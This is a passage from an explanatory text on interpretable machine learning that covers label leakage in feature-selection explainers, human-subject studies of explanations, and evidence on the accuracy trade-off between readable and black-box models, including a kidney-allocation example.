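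With only the valve signal visible, such a predictor assigns a 50% probability to a fault, which gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. The loss is zero when both signals are visible, so choosing both is now the best solution as long as 2λ is below 0.69.

EVAL-X, a separate evaluator also trained on random selections, tests a method by making predictions from the inputs the method has chosen. Jethani and colleagues applied it to the digits and included BASE-X, a jointly trained version of REAL-X.

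| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor (%) | Accuracy with EVAL-X (%) |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |

L2X's score with EVAL-X is about what guessing among ten digits would give. The gap between REAL-X and BASE-X shows that the separate training made most of the difference. An ordinary network with all the pixels scored 97.8%, so REAL-X nearly tripled the error rate, from 2.2% to 6.2%. Some of that loss was deliberate, because the researchers chose the setting that used the fewest inputs while keeping accuracy within 5% of the ordinary network's.

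When there are many inputs, a predictor trained on random selections rarely sees the short selections that people want as explanations. Tossing a coin for each of 784 pixels, for example, almost always leaves between 350 and 434 visible. EVAL-X also rarely trains on short selections, so it may underrate a good one. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2026) describes a broader problem, which is that a single predictor handling every possible set of inputs may be good on average without being close to the best for any particular set. The paper uses a second network to generate different predictor weights for each set. A simpler partial fix is to draw the number of visible inputs at random first, and then draw the inputs.

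### Revealing inputs one at a time

REAL-X stops the predictor from learning a code, but the selector still bases its choice on inputs it then withholds from the predictor. Suppose five independent sensors each give the right diagnosis 70% of the time, so a majority vote is right 84% of the time. The selector can compute the majority diagnosis and select one sensor that agrees with it. A predictor trained on random selections will output that sensor's diagnosis and also be right 84% of the time, although a sensor chosen without using the others is right only 70% of the time.

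Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, define leakage broadly enough to cover this. Label leakage occurs when the selector's choice of inputs gives information about the outcome beyond what the chosen values provide, and feature leakage occurs when it gives such information about the hidden inputs. They prove that a selector avoids both exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the inputs in it.

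Their method, SUWR, meets this condition by choosing inputs in sequence:

1. Start with every input hidden.
2. Decide whether to stop, using only the values revealed so far.
3. If not, use the same values to choose what to reveal next, and return to step 2. An input stays visible once revealed.

SUWR makes its first choice before seeing any inputs, so that choice has to follow the same rule for every case. With the motors, it could always reveal speed first, then vibration for fast motors and temperature for slow ones. Speed, the switch input, then appears in every explanation. Revealing inputs in steps takes more computation, since the selector runs once per step. For clothing images, Oosterhuis and colleagues reduced the number of steps by revealing nine pixels at a time.

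To test other methods for leakage, they used a problem with ten yes/no inputs and calculated the best accuracy any selector could achieve without leakage from a given number of selected inputs. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all beat this limit, which is possible only with leakage. TabNet, a network for tables that selects inputs in several steps, predicted perfectly from two inputs, although the outcome depended on all ten.

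### Replacing hidden inputs with real values

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, return to joint training but remove the marker that shows which inputs are hidden. For each input, the predictor receives

*z* = *m*·*x* + (1 − *m*)·*x̂*,

where *m* is a number between 0 and 1 from the selector and *x̂* is the same input's value in a randomly drawn training record. SAND mixes readings with noise by the same formula, but its multipliers are the same for every case. In the valve and pump example, the predictor now receives two ordinary signals and can't tell which is genuine, so the choice no longer reveals the fault.

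The loss includes a penalty on the average *m*. The penalty grows with the square of the training time, so it is at a quarter of its final strength halfway through training. When the penalty grew at a constant rate instead, the method found 78% of the relevant inputs rather than 98%.

Ellinson and colleagues also extend the theory of hidden switches by proving that a jointly trained pair using a fixed marker can hide a switch input at least as often as its most common setting occurs, without losing accuracy. If 70% of the motors run fast, the pair can hide speed for all the fast ones and treat a missing speed as "fast".

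The test used 11 inputs, including a switch with two equally common settings, and 10,000 training records. The table gives medians over 20 runs for three versions of the problem. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of relevant inputs found and the second is the percentage of selected inputs that were irrelevant.

| Method | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Switch input found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
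| Hide&Seek | 99 / 4 | 97 / 3 | 98 / 4 | 100% |
| REAL-X | 98 / 15 | 88 / 9 | 91 / 4 | 100% |
| INVASE | 90 / 4 | 83 / 1 | 90 / 9 | About 51% |
| L2X | 44 / 65 | 53 / 57 | 53 / 47 | About 58% |

INVASE missed the switch almost exactly as often as the theorem allows. When the researchers added the switch to its selections by hand, the selections included at least 99.8% of the relevant inputs in every version, so leakage explains nearly all of INVASE's shortfall. L2X had other problems, as it had to choose five inputs even in cases with three relevant ones, and it did much better with a million training records. Hide&Seek took about five seconds to train and explain the test cases, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE.

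Hide&Seek was less reliable on harder data. On credit card records with strongly correlated inputs and an artificial outcome that depended on four of them, it found 67% of the relevant inputs, while INVASE found them all. When the researchers added 89 noise inputs to the original problem, INVASE did clearly better on the third version and Hide&Seek on the first two. Averaging the selections of ten Hide&Seek networks, each trained on 90% of the inputs, improved the results on all three versions.

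Ellinson and colleagues write that REAL-X avoids leakage, while Oosterhuis and colleagues found that it leaks, because the two teams tested for different things. REAL-X does not hide the switch, but its selector uses inputs that it leaves out of the explanation. By this stricter standard, Hide&Seek leaks too, because its selector also receives every input.

Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage would be impossible if the replacement values were drawn to fit the visible ones, but they assume that the set of chosen inputs is fixed, when the selector chooses it based on each case. Suppose a yes/no signal is on half the time, and the selector keeps it when it is on and replaces it with a random draw when it is off. The predictor then receives "on" three quarters of the time, compared with half the time in the original data.

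### Accuracy compared with using every input

Oosterhuis and colleagues used problems like those in the previous table to compare SUWR with a network that received all 11 inputs. They also trained a network on only the truly relevant inputs for each case. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What determines the outcome | All inputs | SUWR | Relevant inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: product of two inputs | 0.578 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
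| B: squares of four inputs | 0.789 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| C: mixed function of four inputs | 0.854 | 0.903 | 0.903 |
| Switch between A and B | 0.558 | 0.810 | 0.818 |
| Switch between A and C | 0.662 | 0.816 | 0.823 |
| Switch between B and C | 0.692 | 0.896 | 0.902 |

SUWR came close to the best achievable score every time. The gains over the network with all inputs are harder to interpret because that network probably overfitted. A handful of irrelevant inputs should not lower its score so much with 10,000 training records. Stopping its training earlier might have narrowed the gap.

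Results on real data are more mixed. *InterpreTabNet* (Si, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) modifies TabNet so that each step concentrates on a few inputs, which differ from step to step. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over 20 runs.

| Data set | InterpreTabNet | TabNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 87.4 | 85.6 | 79.8 |
| Forest cover | 94.8 | 94.2 | 84.9 |
| Poker hands | 99.5 | 99.0 | 99.7 |
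| Mushrooms | 96.6 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Blastchar | 73.0 | 76.2 | 75.2 |
| Diabetes | 55.4 | 56.9 | 54.0 |
| Higgs | 53.1 | 52.9 | 63.2 |

TabNet is the right baseline for measuring how the modification affects accuracy. Compared with TabNet, accuracy rose by up to 1.9 points on four data sets and fell by 1.5 to 3.3 points on the other three. On the mushroom data, the error rate rose from about 0.1% to 3.4%, though Si and colleagues call the trade-off modest. Differences from the ordinary network range from a gain of almost ten points to a loss of ten, and they reflect how well each design suits the data more than the effect of selection.

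There is little evidence on how much accuracy Hide&Seek loses by selecting inputs. It scored at least 99.1% at telling handwritten 3s from 8s, as did an ordinary network given all the pixels, but this task is too easy to reveal much. In predicting real credit card defaults, it scored 0.770, about the same as INVASE's 0.771, but Ellinson and colleagues don't report a score for a network given all the inputs.

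### Detecting leakage

An engineer can test whether a selector encodes the answer in its choice of inputs by training a new predictor on randomly chosen sets of inputs, then applying it to the sets the selector chose. If the new predictor is far less accurate than the method's own predictor, the selector probably did encode the answer. When the selector chooses only a few inputs, the random sets should include many small ones, so that the new predictor learns to predict from so few.

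Training the fresh predictor on the selector's own choices would defeat the purpose, because, as *Don't be fooled* (2023) warns, such a predictor can learn the label from the positions of the missing inputs. In the valve and pump example, it would again be right every time. Comparing the two kinds of predictor is still informative, because only the one trained on the selector's choices can use the code. This fits the definition in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024), which identifies the extra predictive power through conditional dependence.

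A selector can leak information even when the fresh predictor is accurate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows that simple schemes for encoding the label can get the best possible scores on EVAL-X. The selector that shows one agreeing sensor out of five would also pass. The engineer can catch it by comparing the fresh predictor's predicted probabilities with how often it is right. Its confidence would be 70%, but it would be right 84% of the time, and the extra accuracy must come from the hidden sensors.

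A more direct test is to take one case, change only the inputs that the selector left out, and run the selector again. If the selection changes, the omitted inputs influenced the explanation. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and Hide&Seek can all fail this test, so the engineer still needs the fresh predictor to judge how much the leakage matters.

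## Whether fewer inputs make a model easier for people to understand

Lists of inputs are kept short, whether they describe the whole model or a single prediction, because people can take in three inputs more easily than a hundred. A short list may still not help them understand the model, and researchers seldom test whether it does. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched the literature on explainability and interpretability and found 18,254 papers, of which only 128 (0.7%) included a study with human participants.

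### What an experiment can measure

"Understanding" covers at least four outcomes. For a mechanic who works with the motor network, they are:

- **Prediction:** the mechanic can tell from a motor's readings which label the network will give it.
- **Error detection:** the mechanic notices when the label is wrong.
- **Appropriate reliance:** the mechanic accepts the network's diagnosis when it is better than their own, and rejects it when it is worse.
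- **Felt understanding:** the mechanic believes that they understand the network.

A person can be good at predicting a model's labels but bad at noticing its mistakes, or the reverse. For example, a mechanic who has learned to judge every case the way the network does will predict all its labels correctly but miss all its mistakes.

### Two inputs or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the number of inputs directly, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a linear regression. One version of the model used eight inputs, including the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms and the distance to the subway. The other used only two:

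price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the two versions gave the same rounded prediction, so the groups differed only in how the model was presented.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. A fifth of them had no model. For each new apartment, the rest guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The table shows how much larger each group's average error in guessing the model's predictions was than the best group's, in standard deviations. These differences are calculated from the published test statistics.

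| | Formula visible | Formula hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two inputs | 0 (best) | 0.6 |
| Eight inputs | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Cutting the inputs from eight to two helped people a great deal when they could see the model's formula, and much less when they couldn't. People can work out the two-input formula in their heads, but seeing eight coefficients was apparently worse than seeing none. A ranking of a deep network's inputs is closer to the case where the formula was hidden, because it doesn't show how the network combines them.

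On ordinary apartments, participants would have done best to copy the model, which was more accurate than they were. But those who could see the formula of a two-input model followed it no more closely than those who used an eight-input model with its formula hidden. The difference was about 0.06 standard deviations, in an experiment designed to detect a gap of $50,000. The two-input group reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower apartment prices.

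To test whether people notice a model's errors, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-input formula prices it at about $1.5 million because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants who could see a formula gave estimates about $37,000 closer to this inflated price than those who could not. The number of inputs had no significant effect in the first experiment and a borderline one in the second.

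Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula distracted people from the apartment. The harm from seeing the formula disappeared when participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and also when a message warned them about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

Every participant could see all eight facts about each apartment, even if the model used only two. The invented apartment had an odd number of bathrooms for a single bedroom, and the two-input model ignored bedrooms. A factory that removes an input from both the network and the mechanic's screen could therefore remove the reading that would expose a mistake.

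Other evidence on the number of inputs is limited and mixed. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) asked people to pick the more accurate of two models from their explanations, and found no evidence that the number of inputs shown made a difference. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 25-participant study by Bansal and colleagues in which removing irrelevant inputs gave people a better idea of how a model behaves.

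### Importance scores and heatmaps

Two studies from 2026 tested explanations that show which inputs matter. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated Dutch house prices with the help of a model that used ten inputs. One group saw SHAP scores for each prediction and another saw no explanation. The scores did not significantly improve people's price estimates or their guesses of the model's predictions, and did not make them more willing to let the model decide.

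SHAP scores may still help slightly. They reduced the error in the price estimates by about 0.10 standard deviations, and the published p-value implies a 95% interval from a reduction of 0.23 to an increase of 0.04. For each input, a third group saw a range of values that would have led the model to predict a lower price. This group estimated prices significantly better than the group without explanations, by 0.16 standard deviations, but not significantly better than the group with SHAP scores. It was no better at guessing the model's output.

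Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how well 200 people could predict the labels given by a simulated AI. The AI sorted curves into two classes by whether one stretch of each curve contained a peak or a valley. The stretch was in a different place each time, and other parts of the curve had similar bumps, so people needed a heatmap to find it. Each person practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's label for 20 more. The researchers shifted some heatmaps so that they covered only part of the right stretch.

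| Heatmap's overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 63% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 53% | 2 of 48 |

A heatmap that was 70% correct was nearly useless because guessing would be right half the time, which is a good reason to check a ranking before showing it to anyone. Even a perfect heatmap was not enough for most people. Only 23 of the 51 people who had one predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could state the rule. The heatmap showed people where to look but not what to look for, and a ranking of inputs has the same limitation.

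How well people felt they understood the AI was a poor guide to their performance. Of those given heatmaps that were 70% correct, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those given perfect heatmaps. A questionnaire alone would have made the flawed heatmaps look far more useful than they were.

### Why counting inputs is not enough

A model with fewer inputs can be harder to understand. Suppose one motor network uses the kurtosis of the vibration signal (a measure of how spiky it is), the energy in one frequency band, and a weighted mixture of all the sensor readings. Another uses temperature, current, speed, load, humidity, the motor's age, the hours since its last greasing, and the loudness of its hum. Most mechanics would find the second network easier to follow, although it has eight inputs and the first has three. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022),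 in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, conclude from experience with real applications that models are "only as interpretable as their features", and that even a regression can be impossible to understand if its inputs are obscure.

A model with a few familiar inputs can still be a complicated function. Cutting the inputs of Figueroa Barraza and colleagues' bearing-vibration network from 100 to three, for example, would leave about 2,700 weights and biases, far too many for anyone to follow.

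Even tiny neural networks are difficult for people to follow. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave people worksheets for calculating a model's output by hand. The models had two to five inputs, and the neural networks had only three neurons in a hidden layer. Of the 930 people who passed the checks on effort, 60% calculated the network's yes/no answer correctly. They then had to give the new answer after a slight change to one input, without a fresh worksheet. Only 54% got it right, which was not significantly better than guessing after correction for the number of tests. On the same task, 62% were right for logistic regression, which only adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum to a probability. Both kinds of model had the same numbers of inputs, so the gap must come from how the models used them.

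*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argues that a linear model with enough inputs could be less transparent than a compact neural network. The number of inputs and the complexity of the function both affect how transparent a model is, and feature selection mainly reduces the number of inputs.

### Selecting inputs that people understand

If some inputs are easier to understand than others, a selection method could take that into account. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) worked with 1,440 participants to develop a questionnaire that measures how understandable an input is. It has eight statements for numerical inputs and nine for categorical ones, such as "I know what this feature measures". People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, and the average is the input's score.

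The scale measures how well people feel they understand an input, but it also includes statements about whether the input is important and fair to use. An input can therefore score badly because people don't see its connection to the outcome. This may be why "partner" came last among the inputs for predicting which customers would leave a phone company, even though everybody knows what a partner is. Selecting inputs by these scores could discard a useful one just because its relevance is surprising.

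In *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026), the researchers used the scores for cost-sensitive selection, which weighs an input's usefulness against a cost. The cost is usually money, such as the price of a medical test, but here it is the difficulty of understanding the input. The method has three steps:

1. Ask people from the intended audience to rate every input.
2. Find the ten most informative inputs, ignoring the ratings.
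3. Keep the five of these with the best ratings, and train the model on them.

The second step keeps out inputs that are easy to understand but useless. The researchers tested the method on the phone customer data, which had 19 inputs, and on medical records with 24 inputs, where the model had to identify smokers. They compared the method with keeping the five most informative inputs. A follow-up, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026), collected new ratings and started with the eight or nine most informative inputs instead of ten. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, in percent.

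| Study and model | Data | Five most informative | Five chosen with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, decision tree | Phone customers | 74.56 | 73.08 |
| Pilot, random forest | Phone customers | 75.05 | 75.26 |
| Pilot, decision tree | Smokers | 76.05 | 75.57 |
| Pilot, random forest | Smokers | 75.70 | 75.49 |
| Follow-up, random forest | Phone customers | 75.35 | 75.25 |
| Follow-up, random forest | Smokers | 75.40 | 75.54 |

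Choosing the more understandable inputs lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points, and usually by almost nothing. Cutting the list to five inputs could reduce it much more. In the follow-up, a random forest with all 24 medical inputs and mostly default settings averaged 83.1%, more than seven points above the five-input models. The models for the phone customers showed no such loss.

Understandability rose modestly, from 3.96 to 4.16 for the phone data and from 3.54 to 3.79 for the medical data. In the medical model, age and weight replaced the blood measurements GTP and serum creatinine.

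The follow-up also tested written explanations that named the five inputs and their values. When 59 people rated the explanations one at a time, on a scale from 10 to 50, the new ones scored 1.03 points higher for the phone data and 0.08 higher for the medical data, and neither difference was significant. Another 60 people saw the two explanations side by side and chose the one they understood better. They chose the new one in 185 of 300 comparisons (62%) for the phone data and 200 of 300 (67%) for the medical data, both significantly more often than chance. People evidently notice the difference when they can compare the explanations, but Rossberg and colleagues did not test whether the preferred explanation helped anyone predict or correct the model. The result supports choosing familiar inputs, but it does not show how many to choose, because both explanations named five.

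### What to ask in a user test

A factory that wants to know whether a ranking helps its mechanics could ask them these questions:

1. Which label will the network give this motor? The mechanic sees new readings without the network's output.
2. Which reading would have to change for the label to change, and in which direction? *Explanation Navigator* (2026) uses a similar question, asking what an applicant could change to raise an AI system's score from 31 to 50.
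3. Is the network right about this motor? Some of the cases should be mistakes, including a few with unusual combinations of readings.
4. What is your own diagnosis, before and after you see the network's? The factory should count both the errors that the network corrects and the ones it introduces.
5. How well do you understand the network? This comes last, and the answers should not be averaged with the others.

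One group should work with the ranking, one without it, and one with the same inputs in a random order. If the random order helps just as much as the ranking, the benefit doesn't come from the ranking's order. Recording how long people look at the ranking would also be useful, because the participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) often spent very little time on explanations of this kind.

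As with accuracy, the factory should decide in advance how large an improvement would matter. Baer and colleagues used a margin of two answers in 20. If scores varied as much as they did in that study's best group, the factory would need about 70 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Few factories have that many mechanics. A smaller factory could have each mechanic judge some motors with a ranking and others without, and compare the two scores. Each half of the test would need a different network, because mechanics who had already seen a ranking could still remember it when judging motors without one.

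## What comparisons of simple and complex models have found

Mechanics can't tell from a ranking of inputs how a network combines them. The factory could instead replace the network with a model that people can read in full, such as a short formula or a small decision tree. Researchers have argued for 25 years about how much accuracy this loses.

### Fitting old records and predicting new ones

The argument that a simpler model must be less accurate starts from sets of models. Suppose one set contains every straight line, and a larger set contains those lines and many curves. The best line belongs to both sets, so the best model in the larger set fits the training records at least as well. The same is true whenever one set contains another. Gambhir and colleagues call the larger set more expressive.

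A good fit to the training records does not guarantee good predictions. Gambhir and colleagues give the extreme example of a look-up table that stores every training record with its outcome. It reproduces those records perfectly but cannot predict outcomes for new ones.

The effect also appears in less extreme cases. Suppose the factory predicts a bearing's remaining life from its temperature, and the true relationship is slightly curved. A straight line has two weights, and missing the curvature adds 0.05 to its squared error. A flexible curve with 20 weights can match the true relationship exactly. As in the earlier linear regression example, if there are *m* training records and the noise has a variance of 1, each weight adds about 1/*m* to the expected error on new records. Each weight also lowers the expected error on the training records by about the same amount.

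| Training records | Model | Error on training records | Error on new records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Line | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| 200 | Curve | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 2,000 | Line | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 2,000 | Curve | 0.99 | 1.01 |

The curve always fits the training records better, but it predicts new records better only when trained on more than about 360. With unlimited data, its advantage would be the full 0.05. There is therefore a trade-off between the best possible models of each kind, but a factory has to choose between the models it can train on its limited records.

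### Breiman's dilemma

In a 2001 paper on the "two cultures" of statistics, Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented the random forest, described a conflict between simplicity and accuracy that he called the Occam dilemma. "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors," he wrote (quoted in Rudin 2025, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*). He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction, and observed that linear regression is usually less accurate than a neural network.

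Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had already rejected this view in 2019. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, she called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. (A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow.) Her 2025 reply to Breiman uses an idea that he named himself. The Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, means that many different models often predict a data set about equally well. Breiman used it to warn statisticians against believing that a well-fitting model had revealed how nature works. Rudin uses it to argue that one of the many good models is probably simple:

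1. Take all the models whose error is within a small tolerance of the lowest error. They form the Rashomon set.
2. If the set is large, it probably contains whole neighbourhoods of models, each made up of one model and every function close to it.
3. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones. A neighbourhood around a complicated polynomial may therefore contain a polynomial of lower degree.
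4. That simpler polynomial is in the Rashomon set, so its error is within the tolerance.

The argument requires that the outcomes be noisy enough to make the Rashomon set large and that the simple functions approximate the complicated ones well. According to Rudin, noise makes complicated models predict new records worse, so analysts turn to simpler sets of models, in which a larger share of the models are about equally good.

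Noise also more directly reduces the accuracy a readable model loses when it disagrees with the best possible classifier. Suppose the two disagree about 5% of the motors. If the sensor readings fully determine whether a bearing is worn, the readable model is wrong about all of these motors and loses 5 points of accuracy. But if noise limits the best classifier to being right about 60% of them, the readable model is right about the other 40% and loses only 5% × (0.6 − 0.4), or 1 point.

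### How far the argument reaches

The first step of the argument tolerates some loss of accuracy, so it leads to a simple model that is only nearly as good as the best one, and a hospital may not accept that loss. A polynomial of degree 8 is also simpler than one of degree 12, but people can't read either at a glance. An engineer also doesn't know beforehand how much of the error is noise, and a new sensor that detects wear directly could remove most of that noise.

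Rudin excludes images and text from her claim. Whether a photograph contains a chair, for example, is not random once the image is known. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate in such problems. The second condition is also hard to meet here, because nobody knows a short formula that recognises chairs from the brightness of individual pixels.

Rudin's own experience comes from noisier data. From 2007, her team predicted fires and explosions in New York's manholes from dispatchers' notes and records of electrical equipment going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which the engineers could read. Their comments helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions. In 2001, Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, had told Breiman about a similar case, in which his readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural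 network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman thought this was an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm.

Part of their disagreement is about what counts as simple. Rudin believes that Breiman had in mind linear models and the decision trees of his time, which a fast but short-sighted procedure built one split at a time. Her own examples include trees that a modern computer has optimised as a whole, and generalised additive models (GAMs). A GAM has the form

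prediction = *c* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ),

where *c* is a constant and each *f* is a curve that can be plotted. In a linear model, the predicted risk that an offender will commit another crime has to change steadily with age. A GAM can let it fall and then level off.

A GAM still cannot represent the XOR example, in which a fault occurs exactly when the valve and pump signals differ. In any sum of two curves, the predictions for "both off" and "both on" must add up to the same total as the predictions for the two mixed cases, but the correct totals are 0 and 2. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes GAMs as competitive with neural networks on tables of data, especially small ones, but less accurate when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many inputs. Some GAMs add terms for chosen pairs of inputs, which would let them represent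 XOR and could still be plotted.

### Comparisons on tables of data

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early comparison by the statistician David Hand, which found that simple models often have more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining 10% can still matter. If predictive power means the improvement over guessing, and a complex model lowers the error rate from 50% to 10%, a simple model with 90% of that improvement has an error rate of 14% and makes 40% more mistakes than the complex one.

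Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, comparing seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular data sets. The test took 68,500 model runs and included an extensive search for good settings. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on such data. This contradicts the belief that only black boxes can be accurate, but a black box could still be more accurate on a particular data set.

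*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine interpretable methods on 137 regression data sets and seven on 79 classification data sets. It included no black-box models, so it measures only differences between interpretable models.

In regression, the differences were large. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM that can include some pairs of inputs, ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was close behind. The plain linear models were near the bottom, so someone who tries only a linear model can greatly overestimate how much accuracy they would lose by using an interpretable model. In classification, EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes did poorly, but the others overlapped too much to rank.

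Two comparisons, each within a single family of models, show a trade-off more directly. Adding squares and products of the inputs to a linear model generally made it more accurate, but left many more terms for a person to read. An optimised method for decision trees produced trees that were much smaller than those from the ordinary method and slightly less accurate, and it took about a hundred times as long to train them. Billa and colleagues call this extra computing time an "interpretability tax".

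Symbolic regression also fell behind on larger data sets. Tripling its training time on ten of them made almost no difference. Billa and colleagues suspect instead that its penalty for long formulas held it back, because the formulas stayed short even when there were enough records to support longer ones. The straight line likewise fell behind only once there were enough records to fit the curve.

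Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) provide the best direct evidence on the gap between readable models and black boxes in *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 data sets, kept the 51 that represented real prediction tasks, and used them to test 16 models, including EBM. They tested most models with one default configuration and 200 random ones. An ensemble, which combines the predictions of several configurations, usually did best. The benchmark uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A model with a 400-point lead over another wins about 10 of 11 comparisons with it. The win rates in the table are calculated from these ratings. CatBoost is a tree-based method similar to XGBoost.

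| Model | Elo rating | Expected wins against the EBM ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 1569 | 83% |
| CatBoost, default settings | 1432 | 69% |
| EBM, tuned ensemble | 1292 | – |
| EBM, tuned | 1236 | 42% |
| EBM, default settings | 1202 | 37% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1000 | 16% |

EBM clearly outperformed one black box, the default random forest, but more often than not it did worse than even untuned CatBoost. The EBM ensemble may also be harder to interpret than a single EBM because, in classification, averaging the probabilities from several additive models generally does not produce an additive model.

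Black boxes have improved since then. *TabPFN-3.5*, a technical report from September 2026, gives tuned CatBoost a rating of 1,382 on the same 51 data sets and the tabular foundation model EXAONE-Tabular a rating of 1,747 without tuning. In *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a new foundation model with a rating of 1,676 ranked only 11th among 99 methods. The gap between EBM and the best models has therefore probably grown. Rudin's statement that neural networks have made no dent in many noisy problems is harder to defend for tabular data than it was in 2025.

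Elo ratings exaggerate the practical difference, however, because they count a tiny win as much as a large one. EXAONE-Tabular's lead over tuned CatBoost corresponds to winning 89% of comparisons. But in the same benchmark, the best method on each data set has an error that is on average 16.3% lower than CatBoost's and 9.0% lower than EXAONE-Tabular's, so both are much closer to the best method than the win rate suggests.

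### Readable rules for donated kidneys

In the United States, almost three in ten of the kidneys that surgeons remove from deceased donors for transplant never reach a patient. A kidney is normally offered to patients in a fixed order, and it deteriorates while the offers continue. If nobody is likely to accept it soon, the organisation placing it can offer it out of order, which is unfair to the patients it skips. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a patient would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers.

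Their readable system, the Arbitrator, combines a decision tree with 80 rules taken from a random forest. The researchers treat leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order as twice as bad as taking an easy one out of it, so a kidney should stay in the order if its chance of early acceptance is at least two thirds. A rule makes a recommendation only if the whole 99% confidence interval for that chance lies on one side of two thirds. The Arbitrator follows the tree and the rule set if they agree, or follows one if the other is uncertain. It refers the remaining kidneys to an expert. In the test, XGBoost took the expert's place.

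On 21,574 test kidneys, XGBoost had an accuracy of 0.815 and the Arbitrator 0.802. The difference was 0.014 before rounding. The numbers of extra mistakes in the table are calculated from the published accuracies and numbers of kidneys.

| Source of the decision | Kidneys | XGBoost accuracy | Arbitrator accuracy | Extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and rules agree | 17,121 | 0.853 | 0.849 | About 70 |
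| Tree only | 1,689 | 0.658 | 0.565 | About 160 |
| Rules only | 1,371 | 0.653 | 0.606 | About 60 |
| Referred to XGBoost | 1,393 | 0.704 | Same | 0 |

For four kidneys out of five, the readable rules were almost as accurate as XGBoost. About three quarters of the extra mistakes were on the 14% of kidneys for which only the tree or only the rule set gave a certain prediction. Many of these kidneys were of middling quality, and they seem to be noisy cases, since even XGBoost predicted only two thirds of them correctly. The Arbitrator still lost the most accuracy relative to XGBoost on this group. A simple model can therefore do worse than a better model even on noisy cases if its rules approximate that model poorly.

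About three quarters of the extra mistakes were the more serious kind, in which a hard-to-place kidney is left in the normal order. The researchers penalize these mistakes more heavily, so the average penalty per decision rose by 9.1%, while the number of mistakes rose by about 7%. The overall gap slightly understates the readable rules' disadvantage, because XGBoost decided the referred cases for both systems.

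### Predictions from similar cases

Another way to make a prediction readable is to show the past cases behind it. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, changed the last step of TabICL, one of the foundation models for tables. Their version, KernelICL, converts the new case and every training record into lists of numbers and predicts a weighted average of the training labels:

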